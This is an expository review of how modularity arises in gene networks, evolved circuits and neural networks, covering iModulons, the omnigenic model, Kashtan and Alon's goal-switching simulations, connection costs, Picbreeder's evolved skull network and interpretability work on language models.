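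The number of sets depends on the data, so it is not a count of the cell's natural parts. *Revealing systematic changes in the transcriptome* (2024) added measurements of cells that had stopped growing, for a total of 1,071 measurements of *E. coli*, and found 247 sets, up from 201 in the previous analysis.

These results are compatible with the map of Shen-Orr and colleagues, even though that map places most operons in a few large, overlapping groups. *The iModulon framework* (2026) notes that about 67% of the *E. coli* genes controlled by transcription factors have only one or two known regulators. Two regulators per gene are enough to link many genes into one large group, while the activity of each gene still follows one or two signals.

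An iModulon shows which genes respond together, but not how a gene combines its inputs. The method models a gene's activity as a weighted sum of signals, which cannot reproduce an AND gate, where the gene switches on only when two signals are both active. Since the gene does nothing when either signal is active alone, both weights must be zero, and the sum is then zero even when both signals are active. The arabinose genes behave roughly like an AND gate. The method can fit such a gene only by adding another signal for the combination, and biologists would still need experiments to discover the logic behind it.

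### Human traits and the omnigenic model

The genetics of human traits is much less tidy. Geneticists compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those who are taller, say, or have a certain disease. These variants are scattered across the genome, whereas most would lie in or near a few genes if the trait depended on a small module. For height, according to *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization*, most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters seem to contribute something.

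Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model in 2017 to explain this. In their model, a limited number of "core" genes affect a trait directly. Almost every other gene active in the relevant tissue is "peripheral" and affects the trait slightly, because regulatory networks connect it to the core genes. *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* puts the ratio of active genes to core genes at 100 to 1 or more. If there were 100 peripheral genes for each core gene, and each contributed a twentieth as much variation as a core gene, peripheral genes would account for 83% of the total variation.

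A simpler explanation is that most traits combine several processes. Diabetes, for instance, depends on blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin, so genes for all three should be associated with it. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, a 2021 follow-up by some of the same researchers, argued that this isn't the full explanation. It found that even a fairly simple trait, like the level of urate in the blood, can depend on a very large number of variants. It also found recognisable core genes and pathways, alongside a large background of tiny effects.

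The omnigenic model has gained support but is not settled. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* (2026) calls it well supported. *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* (2023) cites supporting studies of poplars and fruit flies, but also mentions critics who think the model oversimplifies complex traits and puts too much weight on finding core genes.

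If the omnigenic model is right, a handful of genes can't explain why one person is taller than another. The body could still have modules, because a module with few outside connections can pass on small effects, and thousands of small effects add up. Selection also tends to remove harmful variants from the most important genes, so those genes may contribute little to the differences between people. The model is compatible with iModulons, because it concerns small inherited differences in humans, while iModulons describe large responses to new conditions in bacteria.

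### A tangled system or a weak method?

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes a hypothetical neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few with faulty video and finds that all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that a computer needs the card to display video, but she still has no idea how a computer works.

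Jonas and Kording ran a real version of this test on the MOS 6502 chip. Engineers know the chip's design, so they can check an explanation of it. Nobody could do this for a brain, even with unlimited data, because nobody knows the right answer. The methods had complete data on the chip and still failed to recover its design, so the failure wasn't due to a shortage of data, which many neuroscientists think is their main problem. This means $f$ in the formula above is high for these methods, and their failure on a brain or a cell would be only weak evidence of opacity.

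Transposon experiments are like removing transistors. A list of 240 essential genes, like a list of the transistors every game needs to start, identifies necessary parts without showing what each one does. So it is unsurprising that Hutchison and colleagues could build a working minimal cell while the functions of 149 of its genes remained unknown. Most of the later progress came from other kinds of evidence, such as comparisons with known proteins and gaps in the map of the cell's chemistry.

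Still, the chip shows only that these methods can fail on a legible system. It has a design that a better method could have found. A cell may or may not have an equally compact description, and a weak method's failure to find one is little evidence either way.

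## Circuits evolved by computer: when modules appear and when they do not

Researchers can rarely watch modules evolve in living things, but they can evolve circuits with a computer, change one condition and run the process again. The synthetic biologist's circuit may have been unreadable because its task never changed or because extra wires carried no penalty, and such experiments can test both explanations.

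### Thompson's tone discriminator

The best-known circuit that nobody could read dates from 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how it was evolved on a reconfigurable chip, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections are set by bits in the chip's memory. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells and had no clock. Many people thought this would be impossible, because one cycle of these tones lasts 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, while a cell responds within a few billionths of a second.

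Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured the 100 cells. The computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored it by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. To make the next generation, it copied the best string unchanged and made 49 others by recombining and mutating the better ones. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By generation 3,500 the output looked right, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

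The final circuit is full of feedback loops and has no visible modules. Thompson froze as many cells as possible at constant values and found that 32 of the 100 mattered. A few of those had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. The circuit also depended on the silicon where it had evolved. On another part of the same chip it scored about 7% worse, although another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Heating or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies that the circuit could separate.

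Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to work out what the circuit was doing by dividing it into three parts. When the input goes high, the first two parts stop changing within 20 nanoseconds, and the third holds the output steady. But within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output correctly reflects the pulse's length, so something must record the time while the circuit is inactive. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance on the original chip slowly gains or loses charge during the pulse.

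Thompson and Layzell could explain most of the rest. After the pulse, the first part oscillates in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other two parts turn the start of this oscillation into a steady output. This requires precise delays between the parts. The unconnected cells lie next to the wires that carry these signals, so freezing those cells probably changes the delays. Thompson and Layzell also showed that the circuit was unlikely to fail after long use, because each high half-cycle of the input resets it.

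The engineer who refused to analyse the biologist's circuit was therefore too pessimistic, at least about a circuit with 32 working cells. But Thompson's experiment shows why such circuits are hard to read. Human designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they could not keep track of it. No one had to keep track of the circuit while it evolved, and the score rewarded only the right output.

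### Goals that share sub-tasks

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that simulated evolution produces tangled designs because its goals stay fixed, whereas goals in nature change. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarises the results.

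The circuits had four inputs, and the first goal was to compute

$$(x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is 1. With this goal fixed, evolution typically produced a compact circuit of about ten gates that did not divide into parts. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this one and

$$(x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

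Both goals combine the same two XORs, one with AND and the other with OR, so they often require different outputs for the same input. If only the first XOR is true, the AND goal requires a 0 and the OR goal a 1. The evolved circuits had about eleven gates in three modules, one for each XOR and one to combine the results. When the goal switched, mutations only had to rewire the combining module. Kashtan and Alon called goals that share subproblems in this way modularly varying goals.

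Switching also made evolution faster, especially for hard goals. If evolution takes $T$ generations to reach a fixed goal, the speed-up from switching is roughly proportional to $T^{0.7}$. A goal that takes ten times as long as another without switching therefore gets about five times the speed-up, so it takes only about twice as long with switching. Switching between random goals usually produced no modules and rarely made evolution faster.

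Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used another of Kashtan and Alon's tasks, in which a small neural network detects whether an eight-pixel image has an object on both the left and the right. With this goal fixed, the evolved networks had a median modularity score Q of 0.18. Switching the goal between "both sides" and "either side" raised the median to roughly 0.4 at the most effective switching rate.

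### Why switching goals helps

The 2009 model is simple enough to solve exactly. A matrix $A$ turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs, and each entry is the strength of one connection. A goal specifies the outputs $U$ that certain inputs $V$ should produce. Apart from a constant, the fitness is

$$F(A) = -\lVert AV - U\rVert^2 - \varepsilon\lVert A\rVert^2$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term penalises wrong outputs. The second is the cost of connections, and $\varepsilon$ is small because accuracy matters more.

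Take two inputs and two outputs. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the connections from the two inputs to the first output. The first goal is that inputs (1, 1) should give outputs (1, 1), which requires

$$a + b = 1$$

Many pairs $(a, b)$ satisfy this. The modular solution, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, has a penalty of $\varepsilon$. The even split, $a = b = \tfrac12$, has a penalty of only $\varepsilon(\tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \varepsilon/2$, so a fixed goal favours a network in which every input affects every output.

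The second goal is that inputs (1, −1) should give outputs (1, −1), which requires

$$a - b = 1$$

Only $a = 1$, $b = 0$ satisfies both equations. By the same reasoning, the second output depends only on the second input, so the network splits into two modules.

The model also explains the speed-up. It assumes that evolution climbs the slope of the fitness function, moving faster where the slope is steeper. With a fixed goal, $a$ and $b$ quickly reach the line $a + b = 1$, then move slowly along it because the only slope left comes from the small cost term. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the distance to the line shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 0.25 units of time, but the distance along the line to the best solution takes 500 units to shrink as much.

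Switching avoids the slow part. Starting from $a = b = 0$, the first goal takes the network to (½, ½), and the second takes it straight from there to (1, 0). If the switches are very frequent, evolution responds to the average of the two goals, and the average error is

$$\tfrac12\left[(a+b-1)^2 + (a-b-1)^2\right] = (a-1)^2 + b^2$$

This has a single lowest point at (1, 0), with steep slopes on all sides. The distance to it shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 0.5 units, a thousand times faster than the slow movement along the line.

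In this model, switching helps because two goals determine the solution more fully than one, and the solution is modular only because the goals are. Kashtan and colleagues note that if two goals share a non-modular solution, switching leads quickly to that solution. If they share no solution, which is usual for random goals, the network stays between them and meets neither. When the goals stop changing, the modules slowly disappear because the even split is penalized less.

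Alternating targets do not increase modularity in every model. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated hosts and parasites whose gene networks faced such targets. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, nor when only half of the genes took part in the contest.

### A cost for connections

When goals change, modules evolve because they help a population adapt. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009) contrasts such explanations with those in which modules arise as a side effect. Clune and colleagues tested an earlier suggestion from neuroscientists that modules could arise as a side effect of selection for fewer or shorter connections, since connections take material, energy and space.

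The networks evolved on the eight-pixel task for 25,000 generations, always with the goal of detecting objects on both sides. In one set of 50 runs, selection depended only on performance. In the other 50, selection also favoured networks with a lower sum of squared connection lengths, but this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
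|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The researchers measured adaptation in additional runs that started from networks that already performed perfectly. Adding a connection cost improved performance, probably because networks with fewer connections have fewer numbers for evolution to get right. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results. Combining connection costs with changing goals raised modularity further.

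Part of the difference in Q may come from having fewer connections. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, generated random networks of ten nodes and searched for the best division of each into modules. Networks with 20 connections had an average Q of 0.28, compared with 0.14 for those with 50. But Clune's networks also separated the left inputs from the right and adapted twenty times as fast, which random networks would not do.

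Espinosa-Soto's simulations of gene networks suggest a smaller role for sparseness, which means having few connections. Sparseness was neither necessary nor sufficient for modules, but it strengthened the effect of other causes. Clune and colleagues acknowledge that the best evidence for connection costs in nature comes from nervous systems and blood vessels. In gene networks, a gene may have room for only a limited number of transcription factors to bind, but whether such limits work like the connection cost in their simulations is an open question.

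### Mutations that multiply

Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) argue that real mutations are more like multiplying the strength by a random number. A mutation may add or remove a chemical bond between a protein and DNA, which adds to or subtracts from the binding energy. Binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, so adding to the energy multiplies the strength.

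Suppose a connection has strength 1. If mutations add or subtract 0.5, one of each brings it back to 1. If they multiply by 1.5 or 0.5, one of each leaves it at 0.75, and ten of each leave it at 0.06. Multiplication also tends to keep weak connections weak. Adding 0.5 to a strength of 0.01 makes it 0.51, but multiplying by 1.5 makes it only 0.015. Keeping weak connections weak is the essential effect, because the researchers got similar results when mutations were equally likely to strengthen and weaken a connection.

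The first simulation evolved two connection strengths, $x$ and $y$, toward the goal $x + y = 1$. Under additive mutation, the population spread out along the line of solutions. Under multiplicative mutation, it gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one connection is almost zero.

They then modelled a cell in which signals affect transcription factors and transcription factors affect genes. A matrix describes each step, and the product of the two matrices should equal a given matrix $G$. If each signal should affect only its own gene, $G$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any invertible matrix and its inverse then give a perfect result, and nearly all such pairs are tangled. Evolution with additive mutation produced tangled pairs, while evolution with multiplicative mutation produced pairs in which each signal has its own transcription factor and each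 factor its own gene.

This happened without a changing goal or a penalty for connections, but the goal still had to be modular. When every signal had to affect every gene, multiplicative mutation removed as many connections as it could (6 of 18 for three signals and three genes) but did not produce separate modules. Selection also had to be fairly lenient, or the population could not move away from tangled solutions that already worked well.

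### One network, two patterns of activity

A fly's body plan has to work the same way in every generation, so changing goals are an unlikely explanation for modules in its development. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) proposed that modules can evolve instead because the same genes often have to produce one pattern of activity in one part of the body and a different pattern elsewhere.

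The simulated networks had ten genes, each on or off. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one pattern of gene activity and returned to it after random disturbances. For the next 1,500 generations, the networks also had to produce a second pattern from different starting conditions. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had to switch.

A gene tends to switch or stay the same along with the genes that regulate it. Links between genes that must switch and genes that must stay the same can therefore interfere with both, so selection should remove them. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example, the modularity score Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39, and the best division separated the five constant genes from the five that switched. The effect lasted for at least 10,000 more generations. It did not appear when all ten genes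 had to switch, which supports the explanation.

Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, re-examined this model and found that the result depended on the selection method. In their first attempt, modularity fell after they added the second pattern. Their program always kept the ten best networks and chose parents in small contests, which makes selection stricter. When they removed both features, modularity rose as in the original study.

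Random variation in the fitness test also increased modularity. The original model tests networks against new disturbances in every generation. Final modularity averaged 0.34 with new disturbances. When the disturbances stayed the same throughout a run, it averaged 0.29 in one comparison and 0.19 in another. The varying scores seem to help populations escape flat regions where no single mutation changes fitness.

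Even in the successful runs, modular networks remained uncommon. Qin and colleagues took one of the fittest networks from each of 40 runs, choosing the least modular when several tied, and cut every link between the two groups of genes. This made 24 of the 40 networks fitter. One network's fitness rose from 0.9472 to 0.9502 after it lost a fifth of its links. In these cases, a fitter, fully modular network was only a few mutations away, and the mutation rule favoured removing links, but evolution had not found it. The researchers suspect that random changes in the scores interfered with the search, though they say they cannot fully explain it. Whether modules appear therefore depends on how a process searches, as well as on which networks are fittest.

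### Bacteria in changing habitats

Wentworth supports the changing-goals account with examples in *Evolution of Modularity*. Bacteria differ in which chemicals they have to follow or avoid, how much processing they need, and how they trade speed against energy. These needs occur in various combinations, and chemotaxis systems have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. The ribosome, which builds proteins, has had almost the same job throughout evolution, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. The ribosome is a weaker example than it seems, because its pieces all contribute to one task, so there may be no independent sub-tasks for modules to match.

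Some quantitative evidence existed, though Wentworth says he had seen none. In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) classified 117 species of bacteria by how much their natural habitats vary and compared their metabolic networks, the linked chemical reactions that turn one substance into another. Species from variable habitats had significantly more modular networks.

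Later work did not confirm this. Takemoto and Borjigin (2011), in *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, found no such relationship in archaea, another large group of single-celled organisms. That was a weak test, since archaea live in a narrower range of habitats than bacteria. But Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, could not confirm the relationship in bacteria with newer data either, and attributed the original finding to missing reactions in the older databases. This is plausible because a network with fewer links tends to score higher for modularity even if it has no real modules, as Espinosa-Soto's random networks show.

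The original correlation could also have had other explanations. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* (2012) points out that modularity could be the cause, with modular species adapting more easily and so spreading to more habitats. *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* (Samal, Wagner and Martin, 2011) examines whether modules could be a by-product of having to survive in several chemical environments. In that case, a species would need modules because it has many abilities at once, as in Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's model, regardless of how often its habitat changed.

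The strongest evidence that changing goals lead to modularity still comes from simulations. The data on bacteria neither support this explanation nor rule it out, especially since metabolism is only one kind of network.

### Which causes operate in gradient training

In 2022 a project at the AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in AI safety research, studied when trained neural networks become modular. In April it published a review of the biological theories of modularity, and in June it published a list of ten experiments and invited others to run them.

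The 2009 model is mathematically a form of gradient training. Its networks follow the slope of the fitness function, and its penalty on connections is the sum of their squared strengths. Programmers often add the same penalty to a neural network's loss and call it weight decay.

Large networks train on varied tasks, usually mixed together rather than one after another. In the 2009 model this makes no difference, since switching very fast between goals is equivalent to training on their average. But the two goals in that model share a solution, unlike Kashtan and Alon's AND and OR goals. A network that trains on both of those at once needs an extra input that specifies which goal applies. It can then use a single set of weights for both, so it gains nothing from being easy to rewire. The remaining pressure is closer to that in Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's model, where a network has to do several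 things without interference between them.

Weight decay resembles a connection cost but can have the opposite effect. Clune's connection cost depends on whether a connection exists and how long it is, so removing a connection always reduces the total. Weight decay penalizes one strong connection more than two weak ones, which is why the even split prevailed in the 2009 model.

Depth can change this. In a network with several layers, a signal's effect depends on the product of the weights along its path, so the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other weights on that path. Strong paths therefore grow faster than weak ones, much as they do under multiplicative mutation. Suppose the strengths of two separate paths must add up to 1 and start at 0.01 and 0.04, with equal weights along each path. The second column gives the final strengths after following the gradient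 without weight decay. The last two columns give the lowest possible sum of squared weights when the two paths contribute equally and when one path contributes the full 1.

| Weights per path | Final strengths | Cost of an even split | Cost of a single path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.485 and 0.515 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 3.8 | 3 |

With one weight per path, the gradient barely favours the stronger path, and weight decay favours an even split. With three weights per path, both favour concentrating the work in one path. This requires small starting weights; paths that start at 0.4 and 0.5, for instance, end at about 0.44 and 0.56 even with three weights each.

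Real networks do not have separate paths, however, because each unit usually connects to every unit in the next layer. In Friedlander's two-step model, the modular solution for two signals consists of two identity matrices. Another perfect solution mixes the signals evenly in the first step and separates them again in the second, so that every entry is 0.71 or −0.71. The squares in each matrix add up to 2 in both solutions, so weight decay penalizes them equally. A penalty on absolute values would be smaller for the modular solution, at 2 per matrix instead of 2.83. The function that each unit applies to its sum can also make one solution better than the other, depending on the function and the task.

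Experiments on trained neural networks suggest that some modularity appears even when nothing is done to encourage it. Daniel Filan and colleagues reported in 2021 that trained networks typically divide into clusters more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. These clusters are structural modules, and each may not have one identifiable job.

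Penalizing connection length directly has had more visible effects, but not in every case. Clune and colleagues mention an early study in which networks that learned under such a penalty became more modular, and a later one in which other learning algorithms did not reproduce this result. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark assigned each unit a position in space and added a term to the loss that penalizes long connections. On simple tasks, such as computing a formula made of independent parts, the trained networks separated into modules that matched the parts.

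## The same pictures made by evolved and by gradient-trained networks

A direct way to compare evolution with gradient descent is to examine the insides of two networks that do the same thing, one made by each process. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) did this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small networks that each draw a single picture. The pictures matched almost perfectly, but the evolved networks were orderly inside while the gradient-trained ones were disorganized. The researchers worry that large language models may be disorganized too.

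### Breeding pictures on a website

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, picked one or more as parents, and got a new set of mutated offspring. Nobody set a target, so a user breeding eggs who noticed something like a teapot could switch to teapots. Other users could continue from any published picture. Most of the pictures such networks can draw are shapeless blobs, but users found thousands of interesting ones, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

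Each picture has its own neural network, which takes the coordinates $x$ and $y$ of one pixel, along with the pixel's distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture, which therefore shows everything the network can do. Each neuron also produces one number per pixel, so researchers can draw its behaviour as a picture too.

The neurons use a mixture of functions, some of which make regular patterns easy to produce. A sine wave gives repetition, for example, and a bell curve gives symmetry. The bell curve in Picbreeder is

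$$g(x) = 2e^{-x^2} - 1$$

which is about 0.56 at both $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$. A neuron that receives only $g(x)$ and $y$ therefore treats the left and right sides of the picture alike.

Picbreeder's algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks. Its mutations change weights and occasionally add a neuron or a connection, so the networks grow as people breed them.

### One skull, two networks

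Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the evolved skull network as a layered network of the kind usually trained by gradient descent, without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to match the colours of the evolved skull at 256 by 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, it drew a skull that looked identical.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network has only 24 distinct neuron patterns because many neurons just pass along an earlier one. In the trained network, neurons show irregular patches for 12 layers before the two sides match in the output.

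The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. One weight in the apple network swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way and almost always broke the symmetry. The researchers chose examples that show both networks at their best, but they also published the complete set.

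The evolved network's organisation is called a unified factored representation. It is unified because the network stores each regularity once and reuses it, and factored because the network keeps independent features apart, so that one can change without the others. The opposite is a fractured entangled representation, in which the network has several disconnected versions of the same concept, and features that should be independent interfere with each other.

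Suppose a picture of a simple face has eyes at $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$. A unified network could calculate the distance from the middle, $|x|$, and draw an eye where that distance is 0.5. A fractured network could draw the left eye and the right eye with separate neurons. Both faces look the same, but changing 0.5 to 0.6 moves both eyes of the first face and only one eye of the second. If the same change also bent the mouth, the second network would be entangled as well.

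A modularity score would not detect the fracture, because two separate groups of neurons for the two eyes could score very well even though they duplicate each other's work.

The researchers tested whether the trained network could be orderly but spread each pattern over many neurons, which would make single neurons look disorderly. Recombining the neurons' outputs with a standard statistical method made the patterns only slightly more regular. When the researchers varied random combinations of weights instead of single weights, the evolved skull still changed in recognisable ways and the trained one still fell apart. Training a more conventional network, with one simple function throughout, also gave disorderly results.

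### Selection, or the lack of a target?

The two skull networks differ in more than the use of evolution or gradient descent. On Picbreeder, people did the selecting, the networks grew during the search, and the search had no fixed goal. The comparison therefore doesn't show that natural selection produces tidy networks and gradient descent doesn't.

In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley separated some of these factors by running NEAT with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no people involved. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original networks. This is weak evidence that evolution loses much of its advantage once it has a target, since a larger network is not necessarily a fractured one.

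| | Fixed target | No target |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT | Bloated networks | Orderly networks |
| Gradient descent | Disorderly networks | No established method |

Without results for the empty cell, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms with a single fixed objective to produce fractured networks too, and think that some other way of using gradient descent might avoid them. Their result fits the simulations of logic circuits, in which evolution towards a fixed goal also produced tangled circuits.

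The order in which features appear probably matters. Symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th rounds of breeding, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures built on it. Gradient descent instead trained the network on the finished skull from the start. Because training covered the whole picture, the network never had to predict an unseen part and so did not need to learn symmetry. A network that had to draw many skulls might benefit from learning that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues suggest trying this with two, four or eight skulls, but they did not do it. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) cites studies in which training on several tasks made networks more modular, which gives some reason to expect an effect.

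The weight test may also favour the evolved networks. It does measure how easily a network can be varied, but Picbreeder selected for that property. Users chose among mutants, so a picture whose mutants looked good was more likely to have descendants. After many rounds, the surviving networks had in effect already passed a similar test. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and never selects for networks that cope with a change to a single weight.

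Human taste is another possible cause, since people tend to like symmetry. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images replace the human breeders. Comparing its networks with those from the original Picbreeder could show how much human taste mattered.

### Making gradient descent tidier

Two experiments in 2026 changed how the networks learned to draw. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept every weight in the evolved network that was exactly 0 or 1, which preserved most of its wiring. They randomized the other weights and trained them by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many neurons' patterns became symmetric, though the network was less orderly than the original. Some of the evolved network's order therefore seems to come from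 its wiring.

They also got sparse wiring without copying it from an evolved network. They took an ordinary trained network, removed one neuron from each pair with very similar patterns, retrained the rest and repeated the process. In one case this cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343 and made the patterns visibly more symmetric. Three standard methods of removing weights did not make the patterns visibly more symmetric, even when they made the networks equally small.

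To measure the difference, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight slightly and used an AI model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this check. The standard methods scored 0 on the skull, butterfly and apple. The new method scored 5 to 7% with the weakest training algorithm and higher with better ones. The score also depended on the number of layers, and the best number differed for each picture. The score is crude, because a weight that hardly affects the picture counts as much as one that opens the skull's mouth.

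In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley from the skull study, changed the training goal but not the wiring. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's neuron patterns. The first network had to both draw the picture accurately and keep its patterns easy to reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to compress, and the trained butterfly network did become more regular inside.

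That result is partly built in, since the extra term rewards regularity. The other experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic with 97 hours. Networks often memorise the training examples for such a task long before they can answer new ones, and the eventual jump in accuracy is known as grokking. In one ordinary run, the network had learned the training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new problems. With the best version of the extra term, the median network needed about a twelfth as many steps. (This counts only the transformer's steps and leaves out the work of training the second network.)

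Both studies show that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks than it did in the skull experiment. The disorder therefore depends at least partly on the layout and the training goal, which a programmer can change.

### Does the skull resemble a language model?

Kumar and colleagues present the skull as a small analogue of a language model, with the whole picture standing for all of the model's answers. They looked for signs of fracture in how such models behave. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

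They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for different objects. That's possible, but a single procedure for adding could also give the wrong answer if the model passed it the wrong numbers, so behaviour alone can't show which happened. GPT-4's improvement is equally ambiguous, because it might have learned one general method or just more special cases.

Evidence from inside the models is stronger. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on Othello moves. The network kept track of the board with many narrow rules, many of them tied to particular squares. They also cite work on Anthropic's Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the two numbers. These look like fractures, although using both estimation and calculation for a sum is not necessarily a defect, since people do it too.

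### Tracing one answer through Claude

The work on Claude comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that simple training algorithms produce intricate mechanisms, just as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. They compare their tools to microscopes and the concepts they find inside the model to cells, but add that these concepts are still "fuzzy", unlike well-defined cells.

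The analogy mainly gives researchers a method of building instruments, mapping the connections, then disturbing a part to see what changes. This method can work even if evolution and training don't produce similar structures, so the analogy needs less support here than in an argument that networks must be modular because cells are.

A neuron in a language model often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku that has 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For any prompt, the researchers can trace which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

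When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time. To test the trace, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento". This is better evidence than removing a transistor from a chip and watching a game fail, because the explanation predicted a specific new answer.

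In another test, Claude wrote a line that had to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the line, and changing them changed the ending. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Differences between the replacement model and the original go into error terms that nobody can interpret. The replacement also copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. The published examples are successes, so they have the same bias that readers saw in Alon's textbook, though the researchers report their failure rate.

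Labelling all 30 million features at ten words each would take 300 million words. A short account has to focus on a particular behaviour, as in the Dallas example.

### Training networks to be readable

An alternative is to make the network simpler. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as closing a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark.

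The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall accuracy, and the researchers could explain some of them step by step. But sparser models were less capable for their size. Larger models improved this trade-off, though the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The result agrees with the simulations in which penalizing connections produced modules, except that here the researchers limited the connections directly.

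### Are single neurons readable after all?

Other researchers now doubt that ordinary neurons are as hard to interpret as they seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with learned features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

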